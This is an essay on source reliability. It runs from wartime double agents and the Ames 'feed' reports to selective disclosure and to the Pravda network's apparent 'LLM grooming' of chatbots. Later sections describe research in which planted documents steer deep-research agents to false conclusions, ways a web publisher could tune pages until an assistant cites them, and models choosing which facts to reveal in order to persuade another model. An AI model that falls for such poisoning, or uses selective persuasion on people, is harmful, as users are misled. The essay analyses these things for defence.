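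Garbo's British controllers used most of the trust he had built with the Germans to support the Normandy landings. In the early hours of June 6, 1944, Garbo radioed that the invasion had begun, before German defenders had sighted the fleet. County Highway's *Operation Fortitude* (2024) notes that his German handlers weren't listening. The warning was true and concerned the biggest secret of the war, but by then the Germans could have done little with it.

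Garbo sent the lie three days later, early on June 9. The day before, the German High Command had authorized a move of the 1st SS Panzer Division and the Fifteenth Army to Normandy. Thames & Hudson's *Garbo, MI5's most extraordinary double agent* reproduces his long message, which is in his declassified file, KV 2/69. In it, he warned the Germans not to send reinforcements, because the decisive attack would probably come in the Pas-de-Calais. According to Pattison's *D-Day's Bodyguard*, in August the Germans still believed in the phantom army group that was supposed to land there, and they kept vital units away from Normandy. It is hard to say how much of this was due to Garbo, because the Allies had also put out dummy landing craft, and Masterman lists five other ways in which the Germans learned about Britain, including aerial reconnaissance and intercepted radio traffic.

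Masterman compares running an agent to holding shares in a doubtful gold mine, where selling at the first rise brings a small profit but making a fortune requires risking everything. Naval officers would gladly have used up an agent to save one ship, but MI5 held on to its agents. The Germans therefore saw a long run of true reports before the one occasion when they most needed to doubt them.

### Moscow's feed after Aldrich Ames

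Forty years later, the CIA was the target. Aldrich Ames, one of its own officers, spied for Moscow from April 1985 until his arrest in February 1994. According to a document published by the U.S. Congress, he admitted betraying "virtually all Soviet agents" known to him. At least nine of the first ten died. Risen reports in *Spy's Treason Had Far-Reaching Effects On U.S. Foreign Policies* that Ames also gave Moscow finished intelligence reports and the CIA's methods for validating agents. The KGB therefore knew how the CIA would test a source and could read some of what the agency believed.

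The KGB forced some of the betrayed agents to work for it and planted others. CIA Director John Deutch (1995) disclosed this on October 31, 1995, in his *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment*, saying that Ames had enabled Moscow to pass "carefully selected 'feed' material" to the United States. He was most troubled that the CIA had not adequately warned its readers. Its rules allowed officers to distribute information from double agents if they clearly described the source. A review team found that 95 of about 900 reports from 1985 to 1994 had gone out without an adequate warning. Of those 95, 35 came from sources the CIA believed were controlled and 60 from sources it had some suspicions about.

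Some of the officers responsible thought they had screened out the false parts. According to Time, one sent senior officials 16 reports without mentioning that they came from double agents, on the grounds that the material was still valuable and accurate. Much of it may well have been, but an officer can remove only the lies he recognizes. He will miss lies that fit what he already believes or that he cannot check, and a competent opponent will mostly tell lies of that kind.

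In the opinion article *The CIA*, Powers suspects a worse motive. If the flow of secrets had stopped in 1986, the president would have asked what had happened to the agency's spies, and the CIA had no answer. The three former directors concerned denied knowing that the reports were tainted, and Powers concedes there was no proof that would stand up in court.

Even when the CIA attached a warning, readers did not always see it. In 1993 the CIA clearly stated in a report on Russian antiaircraft weapons that it doubted the source. Air Force officials thought the report strengthened the case for their F-22 fighter, a $73 billion program. Time reports that they cut the warning from the summary they sent to Deutch, who was then at the Pentagon.

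Accounts differ on how many reports reached presidents. In November 1995 Senator Arlen Specter, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, said that 11 of the 35 reports from sources believed to be controlled had gone to presidents. A month later, Deutch said that three or more of all 95 reports had, only one of them from a source believed to be controlled. They may have been counting different things. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Activities* (1997) names President Bush and President-elect Clinton among the recipients of controlled information but gives no number.

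Specter also made the strongest claim about the damage. Risen quotes him as saying that an inflated picture of Soviet strength may have cost "billions of dollars" in unnecessary weapons, although The Michigan Daily's *CIA report* (1995) gives the figure as millions. Deutch found that the effect on weapons programs ranged from negligible to "measurable, but only on the margin". He knew of no major case in which Moscow had maneuvered American arms control negotiators into a concession. But he told Congress that the tainted reports "had a substantial role in shaping the debate", according to Government Executive's *Rethinking Intelligence* (1996). The State and Defense departments concluded in preliminary studies that the reports had played no significant role in any decision.

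Deutch's estimate seems the most believable. The departments were judging their own decisions, and a report can strengthen the case for a weapon without being the reason for buying it. But the dates don't support the larger claims. The Christian Science Monitor's *Spies' Lies* points out that the F-22 dates from before Ames began spying and that defense spending leveled off after 1985. The Pentagon's chief weapons buyer in the late 1980s said he had relied more on military intelligence than on the CIA.

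Deutch promised an independent review of sensitive reports from human sources, and a system in which analysts and counterintelligence officers would help validate a source from the beginning. But less than five years later, the Pentagon's human intelligence service began passing on Curveball's reports without validating him.

### What ten confirmed reports are worth

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a source is controlled, or odds of 1 to 4. Genuine sources are right 90 percent of the time, since honest people make mistakes. Controlled sources are right 95 percent of the time, because the opponent knows the facts and is supplying true ones on purpose. The analyst then checks ten reports, and all ten are correct. The likelihood ratio in favor of control is

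L = (0.95 / 0.90)^10 ≈ 1.72

The odds rise to 0.43 to 1, a probability of 30 percent. The perfect record has made the source slightly more suspicious.

An analyst who expects a controlled source to be wrong half the time would calculate (0.50/0.90)^10, or about 0.003, from the same ten reports and put the chance of control below 0.1 percent. His arithmetic is correct, but he wrongly assumes that a controlled source will often make false reports. The table shows how much the result depends on that assumption.

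| How often a controlled source tells the truth | Chance of control after ten correct reports |
|---|---|
| 50% | Under 0.1% |
| 70% | 2% |
| 85% | 12% |
| 90% | 20% |
| 95% | 30% |

Nobody knows which row applies to a given opponent, although Masterman's account suggests one of the lower ones. If controlled and uncontrolled sources are right equally often, a source's record of accuracy can't show whether it is controlled, whether it has given ten correct reports or a hundred.

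The mistake becomes expensive when the opponent finally uses the source. Suppose a German analyst in June 1944 thinks a second landing at Calais is as likely as not, and an agent reports that it is coming. A genuine agent would report this 90 percent of the time if it were true and 10 percent of the time if it were false. A controlled one would report it only 5 percent of the time if it were true, since the Allies would hardly give away their own plan, and 95 percent of the time if it were false. If c is the probability that the agent is controlled, the likelihood ratio of his report is

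L = (0.9(1 − c) + 0.05c) / (0.1(1 − c) + 0.95c)

With c below 0.1 percent, L is about 9 and the analyst becomes 90 percent sure of a landing at Calais. With c at 30 percent, L is only 1.8 and he is about 64 percent sure. Once c passes 47 percent, the report is evidence against a landing there. The Allies' ten correct reports on other matters raised his confidence in a Calais landing from 64 to 90 percent.

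### Truths that cost the opponent something

A true report helps to show that a source is genuine only if an opponent would have been reluctant to release it. Suppose a genuine source has a 30 percent chance of reporting a particular secret, while an opponent would let a controlled source reveal it only 3 percent of the time, because the opponent would lose ships as a result. If the report arrives, the odds that the source is controlled fall by a factor of ten. An analyst who had put the chance of control at 30 percent would now put it at about 4 percent. Ten true reports that the opponent could release with little harm to itself would lower the estimate far less.

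It is easy to misjudge how much a true report harms the side that releases it. Judging by its postmark, the letter about the convoy gave away a valuable secret, but it did the Allies almost no harm because it arrived after the landings were no longer secret. An opponent also gives up little by revealing a fact he thinks his target already has, or will soon get from aerial photographs or a newspaper. The sacrifice also has to be compared with what the opponent hopes to gain, since Masterman's own rule was that a greater advantage required a greater sacrifice. An opponent planning a deception on the scale of Normandy can justify giving up a great deal first, whereas one who merely wants to exaggerate the range of a missile probably can't.

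Counterintelligence officers also consider the source's situation. They ask who would gain if they believed him, whether the opponent has had a chance to catch or recruit him, and whether this opponent has used controlled sources before. They also ask whether anything he sends can reach them without going through the opponent.

By 1986, the CIA should have suspected that Moscow had the opportunity to control its remaining sources. Moscow was arresting and executing CIA agents, so someone had evidently identified them and might have identified the sources who were still reporting. The Senate committee found that the CIA nevertheless "appears to have done little to verify" their reports. Moscow's motive was harder to work out, and people still disagreed about it afterwards. Deutch thought Moscow wanted to look like a superpower with strong military research. Powers objects that frightening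 the Americans into more spending would have hurt the Soviet Union by the late 1980s, and suggests that the KGB may instead have been undermining Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to end the arms race. Under either explanation, an analyst would have been wrong to dismiss the danger because he couldn't see what Moscow stood to gain.

The answers give some reason to suspect most spies in a hostile country, because nearly all of them have been within the opponent's reach and most large intelligence services have used double agents at some time. The questions help analysts decide how suspicious to be at the start, but they rarely settle a case. Agencies also lose interest in asking them. *Countering Foreign Denial and Deception* (Bruce, 2020) describes American work on the subject since the Second World War as a "rollercoaster ride". The CIA's analysts got their first office for it in the mid-1980s,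 and by 1994 officials had to re-establish the capability.

### Rejecting a genuine source

Soviet intelligence made the opposite mistake by distrusting some of its best spies. Anthony Blunt, an art historian who joined MI5 in June 1940, was one of the Cambridge Five, a group of British officials who spied for Moscow. He sent so much material that headquarters began to find it too good to be true. In 1943 it concluded that all five must be part of a Double-Cross system aimed at the Soviet Union, and according to MI5 it did not accept their intelligence as genuine until a few months before D-Day. Losing much of this material must have seriously harmed Britain, which should have counted heavily in the spies' favor, but Moscow treated the material's value as a reason for suspicion.

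The CIA's best-known case is Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who defected in 1964. He said the KGB had not recruited Lee Harvey Oswald, President Kennedy's assassin, which was what Moscow would have wanted Washington to believe. An earlier defector had warned that the KGB would send false defectors later, and Nosenko had lied about his rank and about a telegram recalling him to Moscow. James Angleton, the head of counterintelligence, and several officers in the Soviet division decided he was a plant. The CIA held him without charge for more than three years, much of the time in a small cell, and he never confessed. An internal review in 1968 concluded that he was genuine. Some of his interrogators never accepted this, and Angleton seems not to have either. When a writer told Angleton years later that he had interviewed Nosenko, Angleton replied that he wouldn't have thought "they would be letting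 him out so soon", according to *Deception*.

The skeptics had good reason to suspect Nosenko at first, because the motive for deception was obvious and he had told lies. But they went wrong by letting any evidence fit their suspicion. They could dismiss his correct information, such as his report of microphones in the American embassy in Moscow, as feed (true information given to win trust), and they treated his errors as lies.

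This violates Bayes' rule, because if a correct report makes control more likely, an incorrect one must make it less likely. In the example above, a genuine source is wrong 10 percent of the time and a controlled one 5 percent, so a single ordinary mistake halves the odds of control and lowers its probability from 20 percent to 11. That result depends on the invented percentages and does not apply to a mistake that serves the opponent's purpose. But to test a source, an analyst should be able to name, before looking at the evidence, something that would make him less suspicious.

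An analyst can also apply his suspicion to individual reports instead of either believing a source or locking him up. If there is a 30 percent chance that the opponent controls the source, a report about Calais is nearly worthless, but a report on a subject the opponent doesn't care about loses little value. This approach keeps most of what a genuine source has to offer. It would have served the CIA better with Nosenko, whose statements about Oswald needed far more caution than his statements about microphones.

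### What an AI assistant should do with a good record

Suppose an assistant working on the export question finds a free website about the metals trade. Over a year, the assistant has checked ten of the site's claims about prices, shipping schedules and ministry appointments, and all were right. By Laplace's rule, the site's estimated reliability is 11/12, or 92 percent. Then, as rumors of export restrictions spread, the site reports that the ministry has dropped the idea. An assistant that grades sites by accuracy alone will give this report a lot of weight.

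But anyone could have published the ten earlier claims without losing anything by it. They show that the site can copy a price list, but they are almost no evidence of whether it would lie about the ministry's plans. The assistant should therefore keep a second record, limited to claims that would have harmed a dishonest publisher's interests. For each confirmed claim, it can check whether other sites already had the information, whether a reader could still have acted on it, and whether it hurt anyone connected with the site. If the metals site once broke the news of a restriction while the ministry was denying it, that article is better evidence of the site's independence from the ministry than all the prices.

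The assistant should also check dates, because a website's publisher can put any date on an article. Someone may have written a "prediction" after the event, much like the letter with the early postmark. The assistant should date a page by when it first saw the page itself, or by a copy in a public web archive.

The assistant has to investigate motive separately. It can list who would gain if the user believed the claim, such as the ministry, which wants to prevent panic buying, and any trader who hopes to buy the metal before the price rises. It can then look for links between them and the site's owner, funders and advertisers. Often it will find nothing, because a site set up to deceive will hide its backers, and so will some harmless sites. The assistant can still look for a source that the suspected party doesn't control. Import figures from the countries that buy the metal would work,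 since the exporting ministry doesn't compile them.

Most websites don't need this treatment. For a typical trade site, the chance of hostile control might be 1 percent instead of 20. Ten correct claims would raise it to 1.7 percent. A report with the same accuracy figures as the one about Calais would still have a likelihood ratio of 7.7, compared with 9 for a site that was certainly honest. As with grading, the extra searches are worth the time only when the answer depends on the source and someone has the means and a reason to fake a website. An assistant that distrusted everyone with a motive would often repeat the CIA's mistake with Nosenko.

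MI5 needed secret sources to find out whether Berlin believed its double agents, but a dishonest web publisher can ask a public assistant the same question every morning, see whether it cites his pages, and adjust them until it does. This is a good reason to avoid fixed rules, such as trusting a site after ten correct claims, because he can discover the rule and easily meet it.

Developers can test whether an assistant has this weakness by building two fictional websites with equally accurate records on trivial matters, such as shipping schedules. One site would be a front for a company with a stake in the user's question, and both would publish the same false claim about that question. A sensible assistant would give the front's claim less weight when the connection is visible, but it should still use the front's accurate shipping schedules.

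## Misleading with a selection of true facts

Someone who decides which facts a reader sees may never need to lie, whereas a controlled source eventually has to, and the lie may expose him. On the export question, the ministry could publish a page about five exporters whose licenses arrived on time, with a copy of each license. A reader who halved the odds of restrictions for each license, as before, would lower the probability from 20 percent to less than 1 percent. But if forty exporters had applied, the ministry could almost certainly have found five licenses that had arrived on time even while it was preparing restrictions, so the page should leave the probability at about 20 percent.

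An AI assistant could check this page thoroughly and find nothing wrong with it. The licenses are genuine, the five cases come from five different companies, and none of the companies is connected to the ministry.

### What five favorable studies are worth

Suppose a company supplies five studies that support a claim about its product. A study comes out favorable with probability 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. Taken at face value, the five studies have a likelihood ratio of

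L = (0.7 / 0.4)^5 ≈ 16.4

which raises an even chance to 94 percent. Now suppose the company picked them from twenty studies, and would have shown five favorable ones whenever it had that many. The chance that at least five of the twenty are favorable is almost exactly 1 if the claim is true and 0.949 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.05, and an even chance rises only to 51 percent.

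| Studies the company could choose from | Likelihood ratio of the five it shows | Probability of the claim, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.4 | 94% |
| 6 | 10.3 | 91% |
| 8 | 4.6 | 82% |
| 10 | 2.6 | 72% |
| 15 | 1.3 | 56% |
| 20 | 1.05 | 51% |

A reader rarely knows how many studies there were, but even a slight suspicion that there were more than the five reported greatly weakens the evidence. If there is a 90 percent chance that the company had only these five and a 10 percent chance that it had twenty, the likelihood ratio falls from 16.4 to about 2.4. A company with twenty studies can nearly always produce five favorable ones, which a company with only five seldom can, so seeing five favorable studies is itself a reason to suspect that there were more.

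Reading the five studies more carefully doesn't help, because they could be the same five in every row of the table. Xiao and colleagues cite 2026 work that documents the same problem in some AI research reports, where the reports' citations support the text but the reports conflict with the broader scientific evidence.

### Filtered evidence

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that might contain a diamond. The arguer cannot lie, but he can leave things out. If enough facts bear on the question, some will always favor his box, and a listener who updates on each one separately will end up believing whatever the arguer wants. The solution is to condition on how someone chose the facts as well as on the facts themselves.

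A simpler example in the same essay, reprinted on the website Read the Sequences, involves a coin that is equally likely to be biased toward heads, landing heads two-thirds of the time, or toward tails, landing heads one-third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky writes that the probability that the coin is biased toward heads "could be almost anything". If the speaker picked those three flips before looking, the probability is 89 percent. If he names three heads whenever there are at least three, it is 59 percent. If he names every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is 6 percent.

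The listener has learned that a speaker following a certain rule said these words, which is different from learning the three results themselves. The same distinction matters in the Monty Hall problem, where a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal an empty room, and the contestant may switch. Switching is the better choice if the host always opens a door to an empty room, but it always loses if he does so only when the contestant has already picked the door with the money.

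In a comment under the original post, Yudkowsky adds that the listener also learns something when the arguer stops. The probability of a diamond rises as long as the arguer keeps producing good points, then drops sharply when he says "Therefore", because he has run out of them. In the example of the company with twenty studies, reporting five favorable ones, with possibly more to come, gives a likelihood ratio of 1.05. If the reader learns that the company has only five favorable studies, the other fifteen must be unfavorable, and the ratio becomes (0.7/0.4)^5 × (0.3/0.6)^15, or about 1/2,000.

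### When silence is informative

Economists have studied what buyers can learn from a seller's omissions. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model costs less over its lifetime. The chart may well be accurate, but the salesman chose which chart to show.

In the basic theory, which Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman each published in 1981, the seller knows how good his product is, and buyers know that he knows. He can prove its quality at no cost or say nothing, but he can't fake the proof. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. If buyers assumed that a silent seller's product was average, at 50, every seller with a product above 50 would prove it. The products of those still silent would then average 25, so every seller above 25 would prove it too. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues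 until only the worst seller has nothing to gain from disclosing, so buyers can safely assume the worst about anyone who stays silent.

It stops working if the seller might have nothing to show. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that a seller never tested his product, and that buyers can't tell. Sellers who tested and found a quality below 33 can then stay silent, because buyers will value a silent seller's product at 33. Even if the chance is only 1 percent, sellers with a quality below 9 can do the same.

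Silence is most informative when the reader knows that the source has the information. For example, a company might publish only favorable results and run a study that has a 30 percent chance of an unfavorable result if its claim is true and a 60 percent chance if the claim is false. If the reader knows the company ran the study, the absence of a published result has a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.6, which halves the odds that the claim is true. If there is only a 20 percent chance that the company ran it, the ratio is 0.86/0.92, or 0.93, and the silence is almost no evidence against the claim.

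The theory also assumes that buyers are suspicious. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) cites experiments in which people were not skeptical enough and only partly accounted for how the evidence had been selected. Its own model makes the stronger assumption that readers treat the evidence they see as if nobody had selected it, but the experiments do not establish that people follow exactly this rule.

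### How an industry can mislead with other people's research

In December 1953 the heads of six American tobacco companies agreed to use science of their own to fight the evidence that smoking causes cancer. In 1954 the research committee they set up sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasized research favoring the industry and questioned the rest. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a simulation to test whether such a strategy could work without fraud.

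In the model, scientists compare an old treatment, which everyone knows succeeds half the time, with a new one. The new treatment is slightly better, but the scientists do not know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every scientist tests the treatment he currently favors on a fixed number of cases, then uses Bayes' rule to update his beliefs on his own results and those of the colleagues he is connected to. Policy makers run no tests; they start out doubtful about the new treatment and listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist sees all the results and passes on only those that favor the old treatment to the policy makers. He does not fabricate results or influence the scientists.

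The propagandist relies on chance to produce misleading studies. If the new treatment works 55 percent of the time and each study covers ten cases, about 26 percent of honest studies will show fewer than five successes. Twenty scientists testing it will therefore produce about five misleading studies per round. In this version of the simulation, policy makers were convinced that the better treatment was worse by the time the scientists were more than 99 percent sure it was better. The more scientists the policy makers listened to, the less convinced they were. Weatherall and colleagues left out the runs in which the scientists themselves reached the wrong answer, at most 10 percent of the total.

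Large studies protect the policy makers because they leave the propagandist almost nothing misleading to share. About 13 percent of studies with 100 cases point the wrong way, compared with fewer than 0.1 percent of studies with 1,000 cases. Adding more scientists often makes the problem worse if policy makers still listen to the same number of them, because the extra scientists produce more misleading results for the propagandist to find.

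Weatherall and colleagues also let the propagandist run his own honest studies and publish only the ones he liked. He did best by making each study as small as possible. At the extreme, he could treat 1,000 patients, count each as a separate study, and publish the roughly 450 failures. But sharing other people's results was often more effective, and it is cheaper and harder to detect.

A third version replaced the propagandist with a journalist who tried to be fair. In each round, the policy makers heard only the journalist's report, which gave one result for each side. They still moved toward the truth, but never faster than when the journalist reported two random results or all of them, and often much more slowly. This is a problem for AI assistants because a developer might well instruct one to present both sides. With the probabilities from the earlier example, one favorable study and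 one unfavorable study have a combined likelihood ratio of 0.875, whether the literature is evenly split or runs nineteen to one. An assistant should instead report the proportion of studies on each side.

Weatherall and colleagues describe the policy makers in these simulations as rational, which is debatable. The policy makers apply Bayes' rule to every result but treat the propagandist's results as if he had picked them at random, which is the mistake Yudkowsky warns about. So the simulations show what happens to readers who don't correct for selection, which may be most readers if the experiments on disclosure are a guide. In the main version, policy makers can also count a result twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed this double counting, the propagandist was less effective but the pattern was similar.

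Money can bias the evidence earlier, when scientists decide what to study. Weatherall and colleagues describe a class of drugs intended to stop heart failure. Studies that measured irregular heartbeats found that the drugs worked very well, but later studies that counted deaths found that they were killing patients. The pharmaceutical industry had funded only the heartbeat studies. The tobacco committee similarly supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose research showed that asbestos causes lung cancer. His findings helped the tobacco industry by drawing attention to a cause other than smoking.

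### The Pravda network and the dispute over it

An interested party can also dominate the evidence by publishing on subjects nobody else covers. Pravda, a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites, may be influencing chatbots this way. It republishes material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than writing its own, and it put out more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Much of this material is false, unlike the contents of the tobacco pamphlet.

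Few people read the network's sites. One had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, The Decoder reports. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than individuals. The project called this "LLM grooming", meaning trying to fill the web with material that language models will learn from or find when they search.

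The next month NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten chatbots had repeated the network's false stories about a third of the time. They included ChatGPT-4o, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Copilot, in versions their developers have since replaced.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute both the number and the explanation. They object that NewsGuard did not publish all its questions, used obscure ones, and included in its count some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation. In April 2025 they gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, eight times each. Of the 416 answers, 5 percent supported a false claim and 8 percent linked to Pravda. Only four cited Pravda in support of a false claim. The links appeared almost entirely in answers to very specific questions that matched Pravda's stories.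 Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame "data voids", subjects on which little reliable information exists, so that a search returns whatever there is.

The low rates that Alyukov and colleagues found are evidence against the idea that the Pravda network has corrupted chatbots in general. But the sample is smaller than it looks, because repeated answers from the same chatbot mostly agreed, and 13 questions put to four chatbots make only 52 distinct combinations. The pattern of links also fits both explanations, because a network that had succeeded in planting its articles would show up mainly on subjects with no competing sources. Alyukov and colleagues have a better argument about intent. They say Pravda translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish instead of concentrating on neglected subjects. Even so, at 3.6 million articles a year, Pravda will cover many neglected subjects without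 aiming to.

Later tests of newer models produced widely varying results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026), covers a study by the research institute Demos of 3,000 answers from five models. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large.

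| Test | Questions about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false stories from Pravda | 33% of answers repeated the story |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Claims ranging from widely debunked to very obscure | 5% supported the claim |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 15 recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran | About 25% failed to debunk the story fully |
| Demos, reported July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned Russian organization | About 17% supported the claim; another 31% used it without naming its origin |
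| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 70% (Claude) and 71% (Mistral) repeated the claim; about 20% and 34% presented it as true |

The tests scored answers differently, but the choice of questions probably affected the results more. NewsGuard had fact-checked all 15 stories in the NPR experiment, whereas GDI deliberately picked subjects that mainstream outlets had ignored. A reader who saw only one row could conclude either that chatbots resist propaganda well or that they repeat most of it, depending on the row.

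Together, the results favor data voids as the explanation for *when* chatbots fail. In a working paper described by NPR, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich also found that AI tools are wrong more often where questionable sources abound and reliable ones are sparse. But GDI argues that hostile states create and exploit such gaps, so the failures aren't necessarily innocent. Lawfare similarly attributes some failures to accidental exposure and others to deliberate attempts.

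A gap can also be temporary. When a story is only hours old, the people who invented it may have written most of the available material about it. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the video, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

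One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says had not happened. Claude answered that, according to Russia's Ministry of Defense, it had. The ministry did say so, so the sentence is true and would pass a citation check. Claude also said that every report it found went back to the ministry and that it could not find independent confirmation, which made the answer much less misleading. Mistral gave four different kinds of answer to the same question over eight attempts, including an unqualified yes.

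Outlets can also dominate a subject without publishing anything false. FDD (2026), a study by a Washington research institute, found state-aligned media in 57 percent of AI responses and attributed this to how much these outlets publish and how easy they are to access. Its list of top sources includes Al Jazeera and Anadolu Agency as well as Pravda. Much of what Al Jazeera and Anadolu report is accurate, but their governments have an interest in which subjects they cover.

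### Experiments with planted documents

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested how a single bad document can affect a long investigation by DeerFlow, WebThinker or Gemini Deep Research. DeerFlow and WebThinker were each run on three language models. For each task, the researchers wrote documents supporting a false conclusion, 5,933 in all. None of the reports endorsed the false conclusion without these documents, but an average of 54.7 percent did when one was among the sources.

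The document's apparent authority and style affected the result. Changing its position in the search results or adding more misleading documents made little difference, whereas Xiao and Yu found that order mattered a great deal. The results may differ because an agent on a long task reads far enough to find the document wherever it is, while Xiao and Yu's models could take only eight steps.

Other language models consistently classified the documents as misleading when asked, so a simple check would have cast doubt on the conclusions the agents adopted. Freuden, Jankowicz and Marcus (2025) found something similar with the Pravda network. OpenAI's o3, a model built to reason before answering, could label the network unreliable and still cite it, according to a passage from their essay quoted by Mind Matters.

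Checking documents one at a time can work here because each document is wrong, but it can't work on a set of accurate documents that all point the same way. The experiment by Xiao and colleagues on medical reviews is closer to that problem because it used only real studies.

Language models can also choose which facts to present. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), one model tried to change another's beliefs by choosing which information to reveal, without deceiving it. Stronger models, such as DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more persuasive. The tobacco committee sent everyone the same pamphlet, but a company with a language model could choose different true facts for each reader.

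### Asking who chose the evidence

An assistant should ask who selected the evidence, how much they had to choose from, and what they would have shown if the claim were false. The person who chose a study is often not its author. Hueper's asbestos research would have deserved a high grade for reliability, but the tobacco industry chose to publicize it. An assistant can track this fairly easily by recording how it found each study. If all five favorable studies came from links on the company's website, the company chose them, even if independent universities did the research.

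As with source grades, developers should test whether this information affects the answer, here by changing who supplied the set.

Exposing people's motives can lead them to disclose less. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (Onuchic, 2022) models a seller who discloses information to steer buyers toward the products that earn him most. If buyers can see which products those are, he can no longer steer them, and he may disclose less. A popular assistant that reported every publisher's motives might have the same effect on publishers. An assistant that only weighed those motives privately could too, once publishers noticed.

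Suspicion of selection can also go too far, and Yudkowsky warns against using it as an excuse to dismiss whatever one dislikes. He says a listener should be very wary when hearing only one side of an unfamiliar question. But a listener who already knows the question well probably knows the best arguments for his own side, so he has no reason to discount an unwelcome fact by imagining further arguments that the speaker left out.

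### Searching for what a supplier left out

The most direct defense is to find the other fifteen studies. The assistant should start from the question instead of the supplier's list, and choose studies without regard to their results. Even a partial sample helps. If it finds ten of the company's twenty studies this way and four are favorable, the likelihood ratio is (0.7/0.4)^4 × (0.3/0.6)^6, or about 1/7. Finding more studies is equivalent to listening to more scientists, which protected the policy makers in the simulations.

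The selection may leave out a type of measurement rather than a particular study. For the heart drugs, searching for more trials on irregular heartbeats would have found more favorable results. The useful search was for evidence on whether patients lived longer. An assistant can ask which outcome the user cares about and check whether anyone has measured it.

Searching in other languages can also help. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that a chatbot once found him a Turkish-language rebuttal of a conspiracy theory, the only rebuttal that existed. He also recommends asking a chatbot to take a "second whack" at a question by looking at the evidence and sources again. He says the second answer is usually better, based on his experience rather than an experiment. When researchers, including Xiao and Yu, have tested instructions to look for contrary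 evidence, the results have differed greatly between models.

Developers could reward this kind of searching if they measured it. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) argues that tests of research agents should score how much of the evidence they cover and whether they find opposing viewpoints, because an agent that is good at finding a single correct answer may be bad at both. Scoring opposing viewpoints would need some care, because an assistant could score well by always finding one study for each side.

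### Registries and complete datasets

A search can't find an unpublished study, but a registry can show that it exists. Medical researchers register many trials in public databases, such as ClinicalTrials.gov, before the results are known. An assistant can list a drug's registered trials, match them to publications, and count those with no match. The registry record removes the seller's best excuse in the disclosure models, which is that he may never have run the test.

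Researchers sometimes leave a study unpublished because they run out of money or lose interest, so a missing result is not always unfavorable. Suppose they publish 90 percent of favorable studies and 50 percent of unfavorable ones. A registered study with no published result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.22/0.34, or 0.65, compared with 0.5 if they published every favorable study and no others. If five of twenty registered trials had favorable published results and the other fifteen had no published results, the combined ratio would still be about 1/42. Before calculating this ratio, the assistant should exclude trials that are too recent to have finished.

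*Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* describes a way to make such gaps visible. An editor reserves a place for each study in advance, and the place stays empty if the study's owner withholds the result. An AI assistant could similarly give every registered trial a row in its summary and leave the result blank if it is missing. Most assistants instead fill the summary with whatever they found.

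Registries are much rarer outside medicine, so the assistant may need a complete dataset compiled for another purpose. On the export question, the buying countries' import statistics cover all forty exporters, including the thirty-five the ministry did not mention, but they arrive late and don't include license application dates.

### When one interest dominates the coverage

Sometimes there is nothing to compare the supplier's account with. One response is to block the supplier. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing Pravda's domains from the training data of TildeOpen, a European language model. This does not affect what an assistant finds when it searches the web. GDI tried blocking a list of 191 sites in Claude's web searches. The sites appeared in 30 of 34 answers without the list and in one with it, but the answers agreed with the false claims about as often as before (10 and 13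 of 34). Perhaps other sites had repeated the claims. The test was small, but the result is more believable because it went against GDI's own hypothesis that such a list might solve the problem.

Blocking also hides from the user that all the reports come from one side. It seems better to tell the user that every report comes from the Russian ministry, as Claude did with Volnoye. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines could warn about data voids and pass the warning on to chatbots. They also want news organizations to fill the gaps. That would probably do more good than any warning, since every assistant could then find the new fact checks.

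If a supplier would have made a claim whether or not it was true, the assistant should normally leave its estimate unchanged, not lower it. Often only one party writes about a subject because nobody else is interested, as when a manufacturer writes the manual for its dishwasher. Alyukov and colleagues also point out that alarm about disinformation can make people distrust credible news, and that Russian campaigns exaggerate their own influence.

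An assistant can assign an unreported event a lower probability if an independent observer was watching and would have reported it. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, tracks which settlements Russia has captured. One of Mistral's better answers about Volnoye included the fact that the institute's assessments did not mention the village. On the export question, a trade journal that covers licensing every week could be that observer, but a general newspaper probably couldn't, since its reporters might not notice a restriction until prices rose.

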